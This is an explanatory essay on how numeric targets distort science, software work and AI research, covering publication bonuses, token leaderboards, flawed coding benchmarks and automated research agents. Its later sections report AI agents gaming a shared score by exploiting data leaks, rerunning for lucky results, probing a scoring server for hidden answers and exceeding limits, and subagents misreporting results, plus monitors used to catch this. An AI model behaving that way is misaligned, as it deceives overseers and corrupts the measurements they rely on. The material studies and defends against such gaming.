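The best-known recipient was a professor at Heilongjiang University who published 279 papers in one journal between 2004 and 2009. The papers reported new crystal structures found by the professor's laboratory, and they earned more than half of the bonuses the university paid in those years. The work was real, but Quan and colleagues describe it as a case where the bonus replaced the goal, since a long project would have paid less.

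China's indexed papers increased about 18-fold between 1995 and 2013. Quan and colleagues credit the bonuses with part of this success, but they did not test whether universities that paid more also published more. They also report that spending on research and development rose 34-fold in the same period, which could explain the growth without any bonuses. Meanwhile, the leading universities had started to correct the incentive. Zhejiang University, for example, raised its payment for a *Nature* paper from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015 and stopped paying for papers in lower-ranked journals.

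In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying bonuses for individual papers and to judge researchers by a small number of representative works instead of by paper counts and impact factors. The policy applied to the whole country at once, which left no obvious comparison group, so it is hard to tell what it achieved. China's output has continued to grow. *Nature* reported in early 2024 that publishers had issued more than 17,000 retraction notices since the start of 2021 for papers with authors in China. Many of these came from one publisher, Hindawi, where fraudsters had manipulated peer review. Some of the retracted work dates from before the ban. But bonuses were never the only reason to publish, and hospital doctors who need papers for promotion still have a motive to buy them.

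### How methods can get worse without cheating

In all these cases, people respond to a reward. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, describes a simulation in which research methods deteriorate even though no laboratory ever changes its methods in order to publish more.

1. There are 100 labs, each with a level of effort between 1 and 100 that represents how careful its methods are.
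2. In each round, a lab tests a new hypothesis with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort), so careful labs test fewer.
3. One hypothesis in ten is true. A lab recognises a true one 80% of the time, and mistakes a false one for true with probability 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × effort).
4. Labs publish only positive results and earn a point for each.
5. The oldest lab in a random sample of ten closes. The lab with the most points in another random sample of ten founds a new lab, which inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change.

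The labs start with an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%, the usual standard in many sciences. The formulas let us calculate what such a lab publishes on average in 100 rounds and compare that with the output of a lab at the lowest effort.

| Effort | Hypotheses tested | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

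The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one, so it founds most of the new labs. In the simulation, effort fell close to its minimum, and most published findings were then false. A student who learned careless methods in a successful lab would use them in good faith.

The careless lab also publishes more true findings, 8 instead of 5. If checking findings took no effort, the careless lab would be better for science. But its readers have to sort each true finding from seven or eight false ones, while most of the careful lab's published findings are true. The company with its hundred researchers would have the same problem if its engineers had to test every accepted finding before building on it.

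Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat one another's published experiments. When a finding failed to replicate, the lab that had published it lost 100 points, a hundred times what it had earned by publishing. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it. A likely reason is that labs are penalized only if their work is checked, and new labs descend from the top scorers, which tend to be careless labs that avoided the penalty.

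Selecting AI agents by output works much the same way. When the company copies the prompts of its highest-scoring teams, it carries out step 5. A prompt that leads agents to skip a control experiment will spread if it raises the count, even if no agent reasons about the count. The change could be much faster, because a new lab takes years to establish and a new prompt takes seconds.

The simulation leaves out several things that might stop the decline. Its journals accept every positive result, even if the methods are poor, and its labs never build a reputation for reliability. The share of true hypotheses stays at one in ten, although a real lab that publishes nonsense should gradually get worse at guessing what to test next. Real universities also consider more than the number of papers when hiring. A company can add any of these checks to its selection rule if it can tell good methods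 from bad ones at a reasonable cost.

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, in psychology and related fields from 1960 to 2011. Power to detect small effects averaged only 24% and did not improve over the five decades, although methodologists complained about it throughout. This fits the idea that incentives outweigh good advice. But power stayed flat rather than deteriorating steadily, as it does in the model.

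### What language models have done to the measures

A paper used to take weeks to write, which limited how many a researcher could produce. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., *Science*, 2025) examined about two million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The researchers estimated from the wording of abstracts when an author started writing with a language model, then compared that author's later output with that of similar authors who had not. Output rose by about a third on a repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, and by more than half on repositories for biology and the social sciences.

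The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom presumably write English as a second language. Part of the increase is a real benefit, because work that poor English had held back now reaches readers.

The study also found that more complex writing went with a better chance of later journal publication among papers without signs of a language model, but a worse chance among papers with them. Editors and reviewers had reason to treat polished prose as a sign of careful work, since both took similar skill and patience. Now that anyone can produce polished prose without careful work, judging papers by it misleads editors and reviewers, just as more of them need a quick way to sort a growing number of submissions.

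The output figures are less certain than they look. Researchers may turn to a language model because they have several papers to write that year, in which case the model didn't cause all of the increase. The method also misses authors who edit the model's wording well. Journal publication is an imperfect measure of quality too, since reviewers may simply dislike text that sounds machine-written.

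In *Explosion of Formulaic Research Articles*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that use a large public survey of Americans' health to link one factor, such as a nutrient, to one disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. With hundreds of factors and diseases to combine, some links will appear by chance, and many of the papers did not correct for this. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, companies that sell authorship, contributed to the rise, but could not establish how any particular paper was written. The method resembles the low-effort lab's, and each new paper needs only another pair of variables.

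In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues classified 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences by whether the research used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists who built on the same work engaged with one another 22% less. AI-assisted research tended to concentrate where data were already plentiful.

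Most of that research used older kinds of machine learning, because the data go back to 1980, so the study is weak evidence about chatbots. Scientists with larger teams and better funding may also have adopted AI sooner, which would exaggerate its benefit to their careers. A contraction of 4.63% is small, and concentrating on fields with good data may be sensible for a while. The two results still matter for a collective metric because they point in opposite directions. A funder who added up papers or citations would record a large gain and miss the narrowing.

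### The case for counting

Before Italy introduced its thresholds, many people believed that its universities appointed mediocre candidates. Abramo and colleagues list this among the problems the reform was meant to solve. A candidate's citation count may be inflated, but it doesn't depend on who sits on the committee.

Spain provides a clean test of how much that can matter, because it chose the members of its national promotion committees by lottery. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015), Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues found that candidates were about 50% more likely to be promoted if the lottery selected their supervisor, a co-author or a colleague. Favouritism seems a better explanation than committee members knowing things about these candidates that a CV doesn't show, because candidates who had won promotion with the help of a close connection went on to publish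 less than others.

Peer judgement is also inconsistent even when reviewers have no connections to favour. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about a quarter of them, and each rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. Peer review doesn't prevent researchers from adapting to an evaluation either. Baccini, a critic of citation counts, mentions evidence that Britain's national assessment hindered interdisciplinary work in management studies when it relied entirely on peer review.

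Counts can also expose faults in the judgement they are supposed to replace. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold compared the publications and citations of 114 applicants for medical research fellowships with the scores Swedish reviewers had given them. A woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to receive the same competence score, and applicants with ties to a committee member also scored higher. When Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the study with applications from 2004, women were no longer at a disadvantage, but a tie to a reviewer still raised an applicant's score by about 15%.

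## What happened when software work was scored by numbers?

A computer can run a program and check its output in seconds, which nobody can do with a research paper. This makes software easier to score than science in one respect, but running a program shows only what it does today, and much of the cost of software comes from changing it later.

### Why code quality is hard to measure

Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run part of the code on a chosen input and compare the output with the right answer. Passing a test shows that the code works on that input. Coverage is the percentage of lines that run during the tests, but a test can run a line without checking what it produced. Defect counts include only the defects that someone has found, so a team that stops looking reports fewer.

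A common complexity score counts the separate paths through a function, a named piece of code that does one job. A programmer can lower the score by splitting the function in two, even if that doesn't make the code easier to follow. Delivery speed measures how soon a change reaches users, regardless of the change's value.

This code from an online shop does well on all five measures:

```python
def invoice_total(price):
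    return price * 1.20

def refund_total(price):
    return price * 1.20

def quote_total(price):
    return price * 1.20
```

Each function adds 20% sales tax. The tests call each one with a price of 100 and check that it returns 120. All the tests pass, coverage is 100%, each function has a single path, nobody has found a defect, and an agent can write the code in seconds.

If agents have copied the calculation into forty files and the tax rises to 21%, somebody has to find every copy, and a search for "1.20" also turns up a 20% delivery surcharge that should not change. If they miss the copy for refunds, the shop pays customers back too little. With a single shared tax rate, they would have changed one line. But when the agents wrote the code, the better design would not have scored higher on any of the five measures.

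### Leaderboards for token use

In 2026 several large technology firms counted something even further from quality, which was how many tokens their employees used when working with AI.

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by token use. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. Gergely Orosz writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably pays much less. Engineers at Meta told him that colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result, and that the top-ranked employees produced throwaway work.

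Amazon employees ran agents on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking, KiroRank. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching them.

Both firms withdrew their leaderboards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29 and described it as a beta version that only some employees had used. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which cites the Financial Times, reports that a senior vice president told staff the ranking was well intended but had led them to inflate their use, which cost Amazon money. Meta's reasons are less clear. It took its leaderboard down within about a day of a press report on the token total, and Orosz guesses that the company recognised the waste. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had wanted more records of AI use to train its next coding model, which the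 leaderboard would have helped to produce.

A Microsoft engineer told Orosz that, to avoid looking like he used too little AI, he asked it questions the documentation already answered and had it prototype features he never intended to work on. Salesforce showed employees a minimum expected AI spend and let them look up what colleagues spent. Many responded by aiming for slightly above the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even though nobody needs more tokens.

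These accounts rely mostly on anonymous employees and don't establish what share of the tokens was wasted. Token counts can also be useful. In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, Conaway (2026) accepts that a leaderboard can encourage hesitant developers to try new tools and can help identify skilled users who could teach others. Shopify renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard", and its head of engineering asks the biggest spenders what they are building, which would probably reveal pointless use.

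The head of Cognition, which sells a coding agent, recommends ranking people by how much they produce rather than by how many tokens they use (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). One company had already set its engineers a target for output.

### A target to double merged changes

A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before merging it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company announced that AI should double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

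| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month, apparently without developers gaming the count. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools, then kept growing as they used them more. Developers could have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the typical request got larger. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

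The count did not show how review changed. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the company moved much of the review work to automated reviewers. If the 89% human review rate in the table also held in early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review then. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

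He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Pull requests that reverse an earlier change grew 1.4-fold per developer while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so the share of reversals fell even though their number rose. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than new features, but the data can't show whether they repaired old defects or new ones written by AI. A defect that an agent introduces and later repairs counts as two merged pull requests.

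The study is good evidence that AI raised merged output at this company and that merged code got less human review. The size of the effect is less certain, because developers chose when to start using AI. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which compares developers within the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where a project's files are stored. In repositories created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was about 12% and could have been due to chance. The study doesn't measure what the added code was worth to customers or how hard it will be to maintain.

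Evidence on review from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

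### From code written to software used

After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before customers can use the software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

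| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that scored its agents by lines of code would record a seventeenfold improvement, while one that counted releases would record 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, one stage of such a model is

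output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because the human effort has not changed.

They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or users need time to find them, and the data don't show which.

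The comparison has other limits. Developers may adopt an AI tool because they are about to start a large project. The study reduces this problem by matching developers on their earlier activity, and it uses tools without AI as a check. Counting releases doesn't measure how much each one contains, so 30% may understate the gain. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger. Still, it shows that coding activity is a very poor estimate of how much software people ship.

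### Tests as the reward for coding agents

No customer can judge every attempt a coding agent makes in training, so the easiest reward is 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. Any fault in the tests therefore makes the reward faulty too.

OpenAI found many such faults when it audited two widely used benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

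In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a correct fix failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems OpenAI selected because its model found them difficult. Still, those 82 problems, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, make up 16% of all 500. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore struggle to score above about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. Further gains could come from memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description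 for some problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no broken ones would score about 70%, so models that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks.

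Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. In training, weak tests reward bad work and make more of it likely, whereas overly strict tests leave good work unrewarded. Weak tests may also be harder to find than strict ones, because a wrongly accepted fix looks like a success.

### Code that passes but isn't fit to merge

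Tests can also be correct but leave out most of what maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, care about. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this in two studies.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four passing pull requests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing pull request, compared with 1.3 hours for the original work. The agent had therefore saved some effort, but four cases and METR's own judgement are thin evidence.

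The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that those projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To correct for inconsistent judgement, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%.

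Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their fixes than when tests did. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while some broke other code or did not solve the problem.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which suggests that developers can reduce the gap.

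### Rewarding code that is easy to change

Maintainers judge code when they read it, but how easy it will be to change later is a separate question. The survey by He and colleagues lists conflicting results from earlier research. Several studies found that AI-written code needed more rewriting or added technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder. But a controlled experiment found no added difficulty when other developers later extended code that people had written with AI.

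That experiment suggests a possible reward for agents. After one agent finishes its code, a second agent could make a typical change to it, and the first agent's reward would depend on how much work that took. In the online shop, the second agent would change the tax rate, and the design with a single shared rate would score far better than the one with forty copies. But calculating each reward would take more computing time, and the reward's designer would have to guess which changes people will want. If agents learned to predict the changes in the test, they could prepare for those and neglect the rest.

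An AI judge that reads the code would be cheaper. METR points out that if such judges give useful rewards for documentation and style, the gap between code that passes tests and code that is acceptable may not last. The judge would also need checking, since code can look tidy and still be hard to change.

### Balanced sets of measures

DORA, a research programme at Google, has long recommended measuring software delivery in several ways. Its four best-known measures are how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team releases changes, what share of releases cause a failure, and how long the team takes to recover from one. The first two measure speed and the others measure stability. A team that skips reviews to release faster should therefore improve on the first two and get worse on the others. Using all four gives a better chance of detecting the neglected work that Holmström and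 Milgrom's multitask model predicts.

Conaway, who writes for DORA, recommends adding the cost of each accepted change and the share of code that needs rework. He also argues that firms should measure teams, because company-wide totals are meaningless and individual scores are harmful. If he is right, using a single G for a hundred agents is a mistake. But he offers little evidence for his argument, and DORA has an interest in promoting its measures.

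DORA's evidence comes mainly from annual surveys, in which people who report fast and stable delivery also tend to report that their organisation does well. The same person usually answers both questions, and a successful company can afford better engineering. The surveys therefore support using the measures to describe good teams, but they don't show that turning the measures into targets improves software.

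The company that doubled its pull requests provides some indirect support for using several measures. Both the number of merged requests and the time from starting a change to merging it rose, so a manager who tracked both would have noticed the queue for review. But a set of measures can improve without any benefit to users. If a team has 10 failures in 100 releases and adds 100 trivial releases that cause none, its failure rate falls from 10% to 5% and its release frequency doubles. The average time per change probably falls too, because trivial changes are quick. None of the four measures would have revealed the shop's forty copies of the tax rate before the tax changed.

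## What happens when AI agents pursue a shared research score?

Anthropic's nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared a forum and a scoring server, were a small version of the imaginary company with a hundred researchers.

### Performance gap recovered

The agents study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers simulate this problem with two existing models. A weak model labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The stronger model might only match the weak one, or it might do nearly as well as if all the labels had been correct.

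Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each training method by its "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

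The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the example, the student's accuracy would be 64.6% with the researchers' best method and 79.4% with the agents'.

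Many of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the half whose labels best fit the strong model's measure of which examples are similar, and reached 0.75.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, and the server scored each submission on the same test data used for the final figure, so the 0.97 includes some luck from picking the best of many candidates. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain, though, because the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics problems the agents had not used to develop it.

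### Agents without directions had the same ideas

In the main run, each agent started with a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools to look inside a model or giving some training examples more weight. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without directions, which soon settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Anthropic reports that these agents made much less progress, though their score was still almost three times the researchers' 0.23.

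To track variety, Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and calculated the entropy of the families in use at each moment. Entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family, about 1 bit if five work on one family and four on another, and 3.2 bits if each works on a different one. Entropy fell quickly among the agents without assigned directions, but assigning directions prevented this collapse.

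An agent scored only on PGR has no reason to try something different from the others. If the forum shows that self-training raised another agent's score, each agent can sensibly try a variant of it, but the group then explores less. In the earlier example with ten agents and a risky idea, copies that all tried the same thing also lost most of the benefit of having ten agents.

More detailed guidance did not help. During development, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many sounded principled but did not work, and the pool leaned towards self-training. A fixed sequence of steps also lowered performance, because it led agents to run full experiments before they had done a small test of the assumption behind an idea.

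Wen and colleagues also warn against choosing ideas by score alone. A training run can fail because of one bad setting, and a search based only on the score may then abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training log can correct the setting and try again. These lessons come from the development process, and the team did not test them at full scale.

### What the score missed

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' best methods, developed on chat, and tested them on mathematics and code. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the researchers' baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on guesses the strong model made before any training, and these were much less accurate for code. This weakness could not be seen in the chat score because the guesses were good enough on chat.

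A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives that method's PGR as 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have performed. The researchers suspect that they extracted the model's initial preferences too crudely, by asking only for the letter A or B. One trial of one method is weak evidence either way. PGR also omits things that matter in production, such as hardware efficiency and compatibility with existing software.

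The agents raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with supervision. They found patterns in the data that gave away answers, kept the luckiest of many runs, and used the scoring server to learn about answers they were not supposed to know. The researchers had tried to make the tests hard to game, but none of them predicted these methods. When the researchers fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

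Two obvious defences did not work well. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents kept gaming the score by using their submissions more carefully. Testing on data from a different source also missed some of the tricks, because that data contained the same giveaway patterns. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had acted together beyond their limits, apparently to understand how the scorer worked.

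### A more careful score for ten problems

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with a score that is harder to game. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small language model out of it.

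The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. Like the product formula for combining teams' results, this favours balanced improvement. A method that closes 90%, 10% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 37% but a geometric mean of 21%, while one that closes 30% of each gap averages 30% either way. If a method fails to improve one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

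The study also limited how agents could pursue the score. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A monitor read the agents' code before each training run, and every agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the result, so that it couldn't invent a rationale afterwards. Each failure also had one more benchmark, which the agents never saw.

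For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour, these methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison. But when agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. These results are better evidence than the chat experiment that a shared score can produce methods that work elsewhere, at least for small models and failures that already have good benchmarks.

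The limit on damage to general abilities was loose because the tests were small, and a method passed unless an ability fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten suggest that the methods do weaken this ability. The agents gained nothing by avoiding losses within the limit.

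A second monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods after the runs and flagged 39, or 2.4%, as cheating. In two thirds of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the study reported none of them. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that these agents did not try hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent might try harder.

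### When convergence did no harm

The agents in the August study converged on similar methods even more than the nine agents without directions had. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used the same general kind of training. Scores still kept rising, and the variety of ideas had no visible connection to progress. Giving five agents different starting ideas supplied by human researchers did not help either.

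One possible explanation is that these agents began with a survey of published research, which pointed them to approaches already known to work. For weak-to-strong supervision, by contrast, the best published method had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so agents had more reason to look beyond it. This is a conjecture, because the studies also differed in their models and tasks.

Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. Chen and colleagues ran two more agents that could use only methods a language model judged new enough. Their scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. But in the simulated conversations, the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

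Sharing results seemed to help. On sycophancy, agents with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for agents without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

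In another trial, closer to production than the Sonnet 4 one, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Its best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised against that same audit, so its score probably overstates the improvement.

### Reinforcement learning raised the average idea but not the best

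Both Anthropic studies used the score as feedback without changing the agents' weights. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared selection with training in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Their system turns a written research idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. One task was to improve an algorithm that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the other was to train a small language model to a fixed standard in less time.

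For selection, a language model proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round. Some were variations on earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and others were meant to be new. The table shows the best result within ten rounds.

| Task | Baseline | Best from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

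The human result for mathematics comes from students on a Stanford course, and the one for training time comes from a public competition. Selection worked, and it beat taking the best of many independent proposals in a test with the same number of ideas. But the search was still far behind the best human result on training time, and of the three models Si and colleagues tried, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on.

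Si and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning, using each idea's measured result as its reward. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on the mathematics task and from 0.194 to 0.246 on the training-time task. The highest reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. On the training-time task, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

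A likely reason is that an idea earned zero if its code failed to run. Ideas that came from longer reasoning failed more often, so training favoured short reasoning and easy changes. If every mathematics idea that runs scores about 0.45, raising the share that run from 56% to 76% lifts the average from 0.253 to 0.343. The whole gain could therefore come from fewer failures, without any improvement in the ideas. Even after training, the average was below the unchanged baseline's score of 0.48.

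This is the same trade-off between safe and risky research described earlier. The algorithm rewarded each idea for its own result, which favours reliable small successes, but a research programme often needs only one excellent idea. Si and colleagues tried penalising proposals that resembled one another, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the first rounds. They used one algorithm and one fairly small model, so reinforcement learning might still improve the best idea in other settings. They also didn't test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data.

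### When the agents had to decide what counts as an answer

All these agents could use a score to check whether an idea had worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, which could create subagents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6.

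They gave the two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They had read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The problems came later, when the agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and dropped the most ambitious hypotheses within the first ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When the other agent's ideas for a detector failed, it argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called a "huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

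The agents did have something like a score, because AI reviewers read their drafts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. An agent can use a PGR score, such as 0.4, to tell whether one method is better than another, but after a rejection it still has to work out whether to fix the paper or start again.

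Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. A handful of runs can't establish that agents cheat less when they have no score to raise, and these agents also had explicit instructions to check their subagents' work.

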